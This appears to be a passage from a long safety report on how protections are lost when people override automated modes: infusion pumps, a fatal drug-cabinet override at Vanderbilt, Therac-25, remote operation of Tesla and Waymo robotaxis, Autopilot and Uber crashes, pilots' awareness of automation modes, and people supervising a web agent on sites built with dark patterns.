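The lowest figure is also the most recently published. Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, found that 3.9% of infusions at 90 institutions ran in basic mode. The data stop in September 2020, so they don't show what nurses do now. The figure is also probably lower than it would be across all hospitals, because these institutions had joined a programme for tracking pump performance. All the authors work for Baxter, a maker of infusion pumps. Even in this group, one set of records showed more than a quarter of infusions bypassing the drug library.

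British figures are much higher. Medical Xpress (2022) describes a Manchester team's study in which 45% of almost 1.5 million infusions used the smart functions, although the count it gives, 745,170, is closer to half. In *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions*, observers compared 2,008 infusions at 16 National Health Service trusts with the doctors' orders and local policy. Only 356 used a drug library, but five of the hospitals had no smart pumps, so this figure reflects hospitals' equipment as well as nurses' choices.

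| Setting | Infusions counted | Share outside the library | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 institutions, one make of pump, 2014–2020 | 13.7 million | 3.9% | Souza and colleagues |
| One US neonatal intensive care unit, 2014–2016 | More than 370,000 starts | 13% | Melton and colleagues |
| Manchester team's study, one year | Almost 1.5 million | 50% to 55% | Medical Xpress |
| 16 trusts in England | 2,008 | 82% | *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions* |

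Library use can vary as much between departments as between countries. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System*, a review, describes a project that alerted nurses and pharmacists in real time to any infusion running outside the library. All six intensive care units with this reporting reached full use of the library, while other departments bypassed it 34% of the time. Staff also take time to adopt new pumps. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units* puts library use at about 65% to 80% during the first year.

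Not every intervention works. *Attributes of errors, facilitators, and barriers related to rate control* summarises a 2018 study by Schnock in which nurses did not use the smart pump or its library in 11.7% of cases before an intervention and 11.4% after it.

Nurses often have practical reasons for leaving the library. Melton and colleagues learned from staff in the neonatal unit that the library offered too few of the intravenous fluids the babies were getting. In the project with real-time reporting, some limits were too strict, and the hospital changed them.

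### What the bypass costs

Hard limits catch dangerous mistakes. Over three years in the neonatal unit, they blocked 160 attempts to exceed a maximum dose, some at many times the maximum. The researchers examined 20 of these attempts and judged 15 to be real discrepancies. In the other five, nurses may have been running the pump fast to fill the tubing, which could otherwise take an hour.

Soft limits protect less than hard limits do. In Souza and colleagues' data, nurses overrode 93% of soft-limit warnings, and hard limits accounted for 68% of the alerts that led someone to reprogram a pump. A nurse who uses the library but dismisses its warnings has little protection beyond the hard limits.

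These logs can't be used to measure the harm from basic mode, because an infusion without limits produces no dose alerts. Hard limits led to a correction in about 1 of every 46 library infusions. As a rough estimate, if the 542,051 basic-mode infusions had needed correcting just as often, about 12,000 would have gone ahead uncorrected. That number probably overstates the harm, since nurses may use basic mode mostly for plain fluids, and many of the corrected entries would have done no harm.

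Most bypasses are probably harmless. The English observers found errors in 11.5% of infusions but potentially harmful ones in only 1.1%, and they judged none of the errors likely to prolong a hospital stay.

A bypass can also appear in the logs as a success. A nurse who meets a hard limit can cancel the infusion and restart it in basic mode. A hospital that counts only cancelled infusions would record that a dangerous dose was prevented, even if the patient received it a minute later. Melton and colleagues acknowledge that such restarts could distort their measure of how well alerts work, though they think the effect was small in their unit.

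### The Vanderbilt death

Charlene Murphey, 75, entered Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville on 24 December 2017 with bleeding in the brain. Two days later she was well enough to leave intensive care, but she was anxious about lying in a scanner, so her doctor ordered Versed, a sedative. CMS's *Vanderbilt Corrective Plan* (2018), the main account of what followed, presents the findings of inspectors from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal health insurance agency, alongside the hospital's response.

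The order for Versed entered the system at 2:47 p.m., and a pharmacist approved it two minutes later. RaDonda Vaught, a nurse helping out on the unit, went to a computerised dispensing cabinet, which normally releases only drugs approved for a particular patient. She typed "VE" and found nothing because the cabinet was searching by generic name, and Versed's generic name is midazolam.

While talking to a trainee, Vaught then used the override function, which opened a much longer list of drugs, and typed "VE" again. She picked the first result, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. The cabinet released it at 2:59. Vaught injected an unknown amount and left. A hospital porter later found Murphey unresponsive, and a rapid response team got the call at 3:29. Murphey died that night.

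Typing "VE" was a mode error, because the letters matched the drug's brand name but the search was by generic name. The override was deliberate, but Vaught used it to get past the failed search. She was not trying to give an unreviewed drug, since a pharmacist had already approved the one she wanted.

The override removed two checks. Several others remained, at least on paper.

| Check | After the override | What happened |
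|---|---|---|
| Cabinet offers only the patient's approved drugs | Gone | Vecuronium appeared in the search |
| Pharmacist reviews the drug before its release | Gone | No pharmacist saw the choice |
| On-screen warning | Present | A red box said that overrides were for urgent orders |
| Label and cap of the vial | Present | Vaught read the mixing instructions but not the name; the cap warned of a paralysing agent |
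| Barcode scan before injection | Not yet introduced in radiology | Nothing compared the vial with the order |
| Watching the patient afterwards | Up to the staff | Vaught left, and the camera was not sharp enough to show breathing |

The missing barcode scan is the most important row in the table for design. A scan just before the injection would have checked the vial against the doctor's order, however the nurse had obtained the drug, so it could have caught the mistake while still allowing overrides. The hospital was already introducing scanners department by department, and radiology was next.

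### Were overrides routine?

Vaught told the nursing board that Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 overrides in three days, and that nurses needed one even for a bag of fluids (WAER, 2022). She blamed delays caused by an overhaul of the electronic records system.

She had an obvious interest in saying this, but some testimony supports it. KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility for Patient Death* reports that another former Vanderbilt nurse, called by the prosecution, testified that all the hospital's nurses faced delays at the cabinets in late 2017 and could use overrides to get around them. The hospital has neither confirmed nor denied that overrides were widespread.

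Prosecutors called the override reckless, and a jury convicted Vaught in March 2022 of gross neglect and negligent homicide. The case against her also rested on other errors. She had to dissolve a powder, although Versed comes as a liquid, and she never checked the name on the vial or stayed with the patient. An investigator testified that state health officials thought the hospital also bore a "heavy burden of responsibility". If nurses did need an override to fetch ordinary fluids, a warning that overrides were for urgent orders would usually have been wrong when they saw it.

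### What Vanderbilt changed

On 1 March 2018, the hospital took vecuronium off the list of drugs available by override. It kept rocuronium, another paralysing drug, on the list because doctors may need it in an emergency. When inspectors visited that November, ten months after the death, a pharmacist typed "RO" at a cabinet and selected rocuronium using the override, and the drawer opened.

The hospital then planned several more changes, which CMS's document dates to 27 November:

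- staff have to type "PARA", for "paralyzing agent", to find these drugs by override;
- the screen warns that the drug stops breathing and that the patient must be on a ventilator;
- vials in the cabinets come in shrink wrap;
- two nurses check a paralysing drug before anyone gives it;
- managers review overrides for these drugs every month.

Typing "PARA" directly addresses Vaught's mistake, because nobody looking for a sedative would enter it. The two-nurse check offers more protection, because it applies after the drug has left the cabinet. The shrink wrap is more doubtful. ISMP's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*, a January 2019 analysis of the case, warns that such sleeves can make different paralysing drugs look alike.

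ISMP recommended that the cabinets search brand and generic names together and require more letters of a drug's name, for example a minimum of five, before listing any results. It also recommended a question that requires the nurse to state the drug's purpose and confirm that the patient is or will be on ventilation. But it noted that some cabinets might be unable to block the drug if the nurse answered wrongly. On those cabinets, the question would help only if it made the nurse realise that she had the wrong drug.

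### Manual control of breathing and insulin

With pumps and cabinets, a person stays in charge throughout. An anaesthesia machine is closer to an autopilot because it can ventilate the patient itself. In automatic mode, it delivers breaths at a set rate and limits the pressure in the patient's lungs. The anaesthetist can instead turn a switch and squeeze a bag by hand, for example to feel how stiff the lungs are.

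On a typical machine, the switch takes the ventilator out of the breathing circuit, so its set rate and pressure limit no longer apply. The anaesthetist has to adjust a separate valve that limits pressure on the manual side. Oxygen and carbon dioxide monitors normally stay on, but some models relax or silence the alarms for low pressure or low volume, which can reveal a disconnected tube. Designers do this because manual breaths are irregular and a patient who is waking up may take a few alone, so the automatic settings would cause false alarms. The patient is in danger if somebody leaves the switch on manual and nobody squeezes the bag. The carbon dioxide monitor is then especially valuable, because it measures the patient's breath whether a machine or a person is supplying it.

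An automated insulin pump loses its automatic protection against low glucose when the user turns off the automation. Tandem's Control-IQ system reads a glucose sensor every few minutes, predicts the level half an hour ahead, and reduces or stops insulin if the prediction is too low. With the automation off, the pump returns to a programmed rate and keeps delivering insulin as glucose falls. The sensor can still sound a low-glucose alert, but a sleeping user has to wake up and respond.

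Control-IQ handles a lost sensor signal more cautiously. The pump returns to the programmed rate but caps it at 3 units an hour, a limit it can apply without sensor data. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* suggests that machines that adjust blood-pressure drugs automatically could respond to a pump malfunction in a similar way, by switching to a fixed infusion rate within set limits and sounding loud alarms for the staff.

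### Therac-25

In the Therac-25 radiation accidents of the 1980s, the operators did not choose a less protected mode. The machine treated cancer with either a weak electron beam or X-rays, which it made by firing a far stronger beam at a metal target. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard investigation in 1993.

In March 1986, an operator at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor back and corrected the letter within seconds. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed the edit she made during that time. The screen showed an electron treatment, but the machine used the strong X-ray beam in the electron position, with no target in the beam's path.

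The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". Such messages were common, and the operator pressed a key to continue, which gave the patient a second overdose. The patient died five months later. Another patient at the same clinic died after a similar edit made the month after the first accident.

The display already showed what the operator had asked for, so a better mode display would not have helped her. The earlier Therac-20 had much the same software fault, but its independent hardware interlocks stopped the beam if the parts were in the wrong position, so the fault only blew fuses. The manufacturer left those interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. Training or clearer labels cannot prevent this kind of lost protection, because the operator's correction was right and the unsafe combination existed only inside the machine.

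### What separates a safe exit from an unsafe one

Clinicians still need ways to leave a protected mode. A patient who cannot breathe may need a paralysing drug immediately so a doctor can insert a breathing tube, and ISMP accepts overrides for that purpose. A baby may need a fluid that the library does not list. Devices also fail, as the delays at Vanderbilt's cabinets showed, and a nurse cannot leave a patient untreated until a technician arrives.

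An override is safer when it removes only the check that is blocking the clinician. Vaught needed another way to search for a drug that a pharmacist had already approved, but the cabinet gave her access to drugs that no pharmacist had approved for this patient. A search by brand name within the patient's list would have solved her problem and left the restriction in place. Similarly, a pump could let a nurse run an unlisted fluid with a general cap on the flow rate. The cap would miss many overdoses of strong drugs but would stop the largest errors with plain fluids.

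The risk also depends on whether another check comes later. A barcode scan or a second nurse can catch a wrong drug after a cabinet override, but an infusion in basic mode may have no further check once the pump is programmed. A hospital can therefore allow cabinet overrides more freely than it allows potent drugs to be infused in basic mode.

Frequent use of basic mode is a sign that the protected mode needs fixing. The neonatal unit responded to its bypass figures by working to add fluids to the library, so that nurses would have less reason to leave it. If the unit had banned basic mode without adding them, nurses would have had to choose between breaking the rule and delaying treatment.

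Extra checks can also do harm. Vanderbilt's managers told inspectors that delays in getting rocuronium could hurt patients more than further restrictions would help them. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the drug within quick reach in intensive care, but a much weaker one for giving a nurse on a routine errand the same access as a team trying to save a patient who has stopped breathing.

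## What happens when a person takes over a self-driving car?

When a driverless car meets a situation its software cannot resolve, such as an unusual road closure, a person in an operations centre may help over a wireless link. In remote assistance, that person gives information or advice, and the driving software decides what the car does. In remote driving, the person controls the steering, accelerator and brakes.

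A driverless car relies on its software to avoid collisions. A path suggested through remote assistance still goes through that software, but a remote driver's commands may bypass it, much as a flow rate typed in basic mode bypasses an infusion pump's dose limits.

### What seven companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026, Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies about their remote staff. Six replied that their staff do not drive the vehicles remotely. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, described the strictest arrangement. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Markey that specialists can only offer information or advice, which the truck acts on only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

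| Company | What the remote person can do | What limits this |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Software acts on it only if it finds a safe way |
| May Mobility | Suggest driving choices, or approve ones the vehicle proposes | Software validates each one and can reject, adjust or delay it |
| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another path | Software will not proceed if it detects a safety risk |
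| Nuro | Give "limited, structured input" | Software overrides input that could create a risk |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | Software will not act on guidance that is unsafe or out of date |
| Waymo | Answer questions or suggest a path | Software can reject suggestions |
| Tesla | Advise, change the path, nudge the car a short way or, as a last resort, drive it | Takeover at 2 mph or less; 10 mph maximum |

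Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in a lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. Waymo says in its letter that nobody has used this tool outside training.

These are the companies' own descriptions of their systems, though Waymo paid the certification company TÜV SÜD to audit its programme in 2025. TÜV SÜD checked, among other things, that the agents' work counted as assistance rather than driving. None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often their staff step in. Only Motional stated plainly that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near miss.

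The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* concludes that every company promised its software would ignore dangerous advice. Six of the letters contain some version of that promise, but Tesla's doesn't. Tesla may have made it in later correspondence with the senator's staff.

Even where the software makes the final decision, the person's answer can make the car drive less cautiously. May Mobility's agents, for example, can approve choices that take a vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior". Cars often request help to get this kind of approval. A car behind a parked lorry might wait for an hour unless a person approves driving around it.

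### Which protections stay on when Tesla's staff drive?

Tesla told Markey that remote driving lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for somebody to reach it. According to its letter, an operator can take control only at 2 mph or less, after trying every other option, and only if the driving software grants access. The car then cannot go faster than 10 mph.

Tesla also described a "safety envelope" that limits acceleration as well as speed during remote actions. It requires a good connection and healthy vehicle systems before the car accepts a command. It also requires the car to be stationary when direct control begins, which is slightly stricter than the 2 mph limit given elsewhere in the letter.

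None of these conditions is a check for obstacles. Tesla did not tell Markey whether automatic braking or any other collision avoidance stays on while an operator drives. It introduced its list with "such as", so the envelope may include protections it did not mention. The public record therefore does not show whether a remotely driven Tesla would brake for something the operator had not seen.

The speed cap mainly reduces the harm from a collision. A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so at 10 mph it has one-ninth of the energy it would have at 30 mph. Even at 10 mph, it can still hit a fence or knock down a pedestrian.

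The operator also sees the road with a delay. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 10 mph covers about 1.3 metres in that time. Tesla gave Markey no figure for its delay, although it was the only company of the seven to say that its staff sometimes drive remotely.

### The Tesla crashes under remote control

Tesla has to report its robotaxi crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes three reported crashes in which a remote operator had taken over the car.

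In July 2025, a car would not move forward, and the safety monitor on board asked for help. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, a monitor asked for help with navigation, and a remote operator took over and drove into a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph.

The third crash happened in Houston in May 2026, after a car stopped on a dead-end road. Tesla says the driving software was "being supported remotely" when the car went onto a grassy slope, and the operator "continued to recover the vehicle" when it hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph. This account doesn't make clear whether the software or the operator was in control when the car left the road. Nobody was hurt, but Tesla reported property damage.

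Markey asked Tesla for details of any crash in which remote assistance played a part. Tesla replied in March 2026, after the first two crashes, but did not answer that question. Its accounts of the crashes became public in May, when it stopped redacting them.

All three speeds were below 10 mph, so the cap may well have worked as Tesla described. The crashes do not show that collision avoidance was off. It may have been on and missed the object, which is plausible for a stump hidden in grass but less so for a metal fence. Or the operator's command to accelerate may have overridden it after it detected the object.

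Tesla's other filings don't settle the matter. The newsletter writer Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counts five crashes under remote control in the NHTSA data available by late November. Tesla filed all five with its driving system "verified engaged", although its own accounts describe a person driving remotely. NHTSA's reporting order covers crashes up to 30 seconds after the system was last in use, so "engaged" may refer to the moments before the takeover. The newsletter is critical of Tesla, but its finding of no remote driver in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox fits what both companies told Markey.

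Electrek notes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. Interventions that ended well would not appear in crash reports, so this is less damning than it sounds. Tesla has not published the total number of remote interventions, so nobody outside the company can tell how often they fail.

### Key Largo and the accelerator pedal

A driver in the car can also disable its automatic braking without meaning to. On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steered and could control the speed, but McGee was pressing the accelerator to go faster than the speed he had set. This overrode the automatic braking but left the automatic steering on.

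McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee testified that he had expected the car to warn him and brake if something was in front of it.

The driver's position resembled that of the captain on Asiana Flight 214. He had taken over control of the speed but still relied on a protection that doing so had switched off. The car was still steering itself, which probably made the mistake easier, because it gave him little reason to suspect that any other protection was off.

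Drivers need to be able to overrule automatic braking, because a car might brake for a shadow, or stop on a level crossing when the driver can see a train coming. These situations call for a short, deliberate push on the accelerator, but McGee's foot had been on it for some time, and he was not looking at the road. A rule that treats all pressure on the pedal as a decision not to brake cannot distinguish the two. The force threshold on an autopilot has a similar weakness.

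In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator. In February 2026, the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, which left Tesla to appeal.

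The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let drivers use it on roads it was not designed for. The jury did not have to say which argument persuaded it, so the verdict is not necessarily a ruling on the pedal alone.

### Tempe and the braking that worked only for human drivers

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Volvo had fitted the car with automatic emergency braking, which worked when a person drove, but Uber had arranged for it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving.

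The NTSB's investigation found technical reasons for this. Uber's radars and Volvo's could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands if both sent them. Uber could have made up for the loss in its own software, but it had restricted hard braking there too, because false alarms might make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. It relied on the operator behind the wheel to step in, but she was watching a television programme on her phone.

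Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. It identified a collision as imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact, then delayed its response by one second, as Uber had designed it to do when it detected an emergency.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its own braking switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 simulations, and in the other three it slowed to less than 10 mph before hitting her. Volvo had an interest in showing that its product worked, but the margin is large. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and kept Volvo's braking on whether a person or the computer was driving, so the conflict between the two systems could have been solved earlier.

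A takeover can also restore a protection. If the operator in the Tempe crash had taken the wheel a few seconds earlier, she would have regained control of the car and Volvo's emergency braking would have switched back on.

### The Waymo car that stopped for a school bus

With remote assistance, the software keeps driving. But in Austin, Texas, a remote assistant's answer led a car to stop taking a precaution it had already begun.

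According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a school bus was stopped to pick up children at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus and stay stopped. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

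The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but nobody was hit.

Waymo had told Markey that its software can reject unsafe suggestions. Its letter describes a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The software could compare that advice with what its sensors detected. The bus question was different because the agent supplied a fact the software had requested. If the software was uncertain about the signals, it had little basis for rejecting the answer. But Waymo's cars sometimes send questions even when they could confidently proceed, so the question alone does not show how uncertain this one was.

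The car's collision avoidance was probably still working. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers earlier incidents with school buses, states that the sensors for detecting people and avoiding collisions stayed fully functional as the cars drove past. However, the law makes drivers wait because a child may run out from behind the bus too late for even an alert driver to stop. The agent's answer removed the protection of waiting, so the car could rely only on reacting in time.

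Of the four mechanisms, this comes closest to a design that leaves the checking to a person, but the agent was not well placed to check. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Agents do not watch any car continuously, so an agent first sees a scene when the question arrives. Waymo also judges agents partly on how quickly they handle requests. Investigators have not said whether haste played any part on 12 January.

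Markey's office asks whether the agent lacked a US driver's licence or was looking at an outdated picture, but a poor view of the bus or a misreading of the scene seems more probable. The NTSB has not given a cause. The agent probably had a US licence, because Waymo's agents without one work in the Philippines and this one was in Michigan. An outdated picture also seems unlikely, because the typical delay to Waymo's American centres is about 150 milliseconds and the bus stood still long enough for four other vehicles to pass it before the agent replied.

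A wrong "no" could have killed a child, whereas a wrong "yes" would only have made the car wait briefly. Waymo could therefore have the software accept "yes" at once but act on "no" only after a further check, such as confirmation from a second agent or camera images showing that the stop arms had folded back.

### What investigators have found since

Remote advice explains only some of Waymo's trouble with school buses. The recall report attributes the earlier incidents to the software itself. Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After an update in August 2025, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to this behaviour. It finished installing a fix on 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December.

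The incident on 12 January came eight weeks after that correction. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the correction was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the correction was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA has kept the total number confidential and has not said how many involved a remote agent. If many of them did, correcting the driving software would not have been enough.

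Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, though the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Citations also depend on somebody recording the violation. Austin's buses have cameras, but reports from Atlanta have relied on people who happened to be watching.

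Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning, so human driving is a poor standard. Even so, the safety researcher Phil Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, roughly calculated that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than people at illegally passing school buses. He wrote before the NTSB published its preliminary account and expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean early 2027 at the soonest.

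## Do people notice that a protection has gone?

People often don't notice. In simulator tests, many airline pilots lost track of what the automation was doing, and some looked straight at the mode display without acting on it. Researchers have mostly tested whether people understand the current mode, so the evidence on lost protections is partly indirect.

Someone who takes over needs to know which mode is active, which protections that mode has, and what the next action would do without them. Mira, the sales manager who took over her agent's mail window, knew only which mode was active.

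### What pilots know about their automation

In the early 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied 20 airline pilots on a simulated one-hour flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300. Fourteen had airline experience with the aircraft's flight management system, the computer that can follow a programmed route, and six were finishing their training on it. The researchers watched how the pilots handled planned events and asked them what the automation would do next.

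Few of the pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but most had trouble when asked how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots, if a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting the autothrottle, the levers advance again to take-off power. Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle. When the researchers asked directly whether they would disconnect it, three realised that they had missed a step. One of the four who answered correctly thought of disconnecting it only as standard procedure and did not know what would happen otherwise.

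These pilots knew the autothrottle was on, but most did not know what pulling the levers would do in that mode. In a real aborted take-off they would feel the levers move, and two said they would hold the levers back "just in case". The answers may therefore overstate how many pilots would get into difficulty.

Later in the flight, the experimenters cut the radio signal that guides the aircraft down to the runway, and the guidance symbols disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at it. Only about half could explain what the loss meant for the aircraft. A person may see even less when a protection is lost, because a scan that has stopped looks the same as one that has found nothing.

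Pilots also seem to overestimate what they know. In an earlier survey by the aviation researcher Earl Wiener, only about 20% of Boeing 757 pilots who had flown the aircraft for more than a year said there were modes and features they still did not understand. In Sarter and Woods's experiment, more than 14 of the 20 pilots had difficulty with each of seven tasks. One pilot said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." A company that asks its staff whether they understand its takeover button may therefore get reassuring but mistaken answers.

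### Looking at the display without acting on it

An eye tracker can show whether a pilot missed a mode display or looked at it and did nothing. Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens used one in a study published in 2007. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a talk Mumaw gave while working for Boeing, describes the set-up. Ten captains and ten first officers flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers recorded the pilots' eye movements and actions, and tested their understanding afterwards. They also inserted some false mode labels to see whether anyone would notice.

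Mumaw and Billman describe an event in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* in which a cruising aircraft reached the point where it should start to descend, but was in a mode that would keep it level. Four of the 20 pilots made sure the right mode was on in time. Nine of the other 16 had looked at the label for the wrong mode but did not change the mode. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and could not explain the failure.

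A more conspicuous label might have helped the seven who apparently never looked, but it is less clear whether it would have helped the nine who did. Some of the nine may have been thinking about something else. Mumaw and Billman point out that a pilot can be looking at a display while listening to the radio or daydreaming. Others may have read the label without knowing what the mode did. The counts don't separate these explanations, which call for different remedies.

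The study also found that pilots watched basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, much more than the displays showing how the automation was set. This is a reasonable priority for a pilot but a poor way to detect a lost protection, because the speed can look normal until the protection is needed.

A second pilot is a weaker safeguard than it might seem, because two people who look at the same instruments are likely to miss the same mode label. *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* (Jarvis, 2017) notes that researchers had tended to study one pilot at a time, usually the one flying. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020), a NASA review, reports that in studies comparing the two roles, the monitoring pilot looked at broadly the same places as the flying pilot.

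### Drivers who get control back

Drivers usually have less time than pilots to work out what has changed. Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, describe a driving-simulator experiment in which the automation failed without warning. Each participant drove once while watching the road and reading out the words on roadside signs, and once while also doing a visual search task on a screen near the gear lever. With the extra task, they took longer to regain control after the failure and left their lane more often.

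The drivers' eye movements were also more erratic, probably because they were looking back and forth between the road and a dashboard display that showed whether the automation was on. A driver who checks such a display only after something has gone wrong has to take attention off the road to read it.

In most takeover experiments, drivers put their hands back on the wheel within a few seconds but take longer to drive well again. In a 2014 simulator study, Merat and four colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their position in the lane. A car at 70 mph covers more than a kilometre in that time. Drivers did better when the automation switched off at regular intervals, but real emergencies aren't that predictable. The study measured steering, so it doesn't show how long drivers take to work out which protections are still on.

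Merat and Louw concluded in 2020 that nobody had found a widely applicable way to hand control back to a driver. They also warned that manufacturers can change how a car behaves with an overnight software update, so a driver who understood the modes last month may not understand them now.

Drivers sometimes take over from a partly automated car by accident. For *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity*, Perry and Ammari (2026) interviewed 16 American drivers, 12 of them Tesla owners, who had all had their partly automated cars for at least six months. One said that most of his takeovers were accidental. He would tap the brake by reflex on entering a corner, or flinch and grip the wheel, and find himself driving. He kept his elbow on the armrest so that he could press on the wheel just enough for the car to detect him. Another driver said that barely touching the brake pedal switched the system off.

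These drivers knew they had taken over, at least by the time they described it. Drivers can't report disengagements they never noticed, so interviews provide little evidence of how common those are. The interviews do show that experienced users trigger takeovers without meaning to, and a confirmation step that assumes a deliberate decision would not suit these cases.

### People supervising a web agent

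In the experiment closest to Mira's situation, people watched an agent use websites. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 mock websites, each with one dark pattern, a design that manipulates users into choices they might not otherwise make. An example is a pre-ticked box to share the user's data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's agent Operator on the other eight. To imitate Operator's "watch mode", in which the user follows the agent's actions and can step in, participants watched a recording. They could pause it, let it run to approve the agent's actions, or skip to reject them.

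Supervising the agent raised the success rate in ten of the 16 tasks, made no difference in four where everyone had already succeeded, and lowered it in two. These are the researchers' own figures, and they are weaker than the researchers' claim that people fell for fewer of the tricks in 14 tasks when they supervised the agent. Roughly 11 people did each task in each condition, so one person's choice could shift a rate by about nine percentage points.

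Much of the improvement probably came from the agent. When the researchers tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided 11 of the 16 tricks. In the other five tasks it stopped to ask the user, so those five are a better test of what the supervisor added.

| Trick on the website | Avoided it working alone | Avoided it supervising the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
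| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Optional registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |

The average for these five tasks rose from about 33% to 54%. That is a real benefit if it holds up in a larger sample, but supervisors still fell for nearly half the tricks. Some succeeded without spotting anything, because they rejected the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected.

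Supervising the agent narrowed people's attention. Participants reported noticing no dark pattern in 66% of cases when they supervised, compared with 59% when they worked alone. The difference is small, but their explanations support it. Several looked only at the product the agent had picked, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Eight described switching between panels showing the agent's plan and its actions, which often made them miss actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

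Nobody in this study took over from the agent, so it can't show whether people notice when a protection stops. It does suggest that a supervisor who has followed only the agent's path through a page may take control without having read the rest, much as Mira corrected a date without reading the paragraph below it.

### Would a better display or more training be enough?

Displays and training help with different parts of the problem. Training cannot help a user notice that a scan has stopped if nothing on the screen shows it. The pilots who looked at the mode label and did nothing might have done better with a label that stated the consequence, such as "will not descend". Similarly, "outgoing mail is not being scanned" would be more useful to Mira than "you are in control". This is an inference from why people failed, and the pilot experiments did not test such labels.

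Experience reduces some mode errors. In Sarter and Woods's simulator, five of the six pilots still in training forgot at least once to switch on a mode after entering its settings, but only two of the 14 experienced pilots did. On most other tasks, including the aborted take-off, experience made no major difference. Airline pilots seldom abandon a take-off at 40 knots, so they have few chances in ordinary flying to discover that they have misunderstood the autothrottle. Likewise, a person could send unscanned mail for years without learning that the scan was off, if none of it contained anything confidential.

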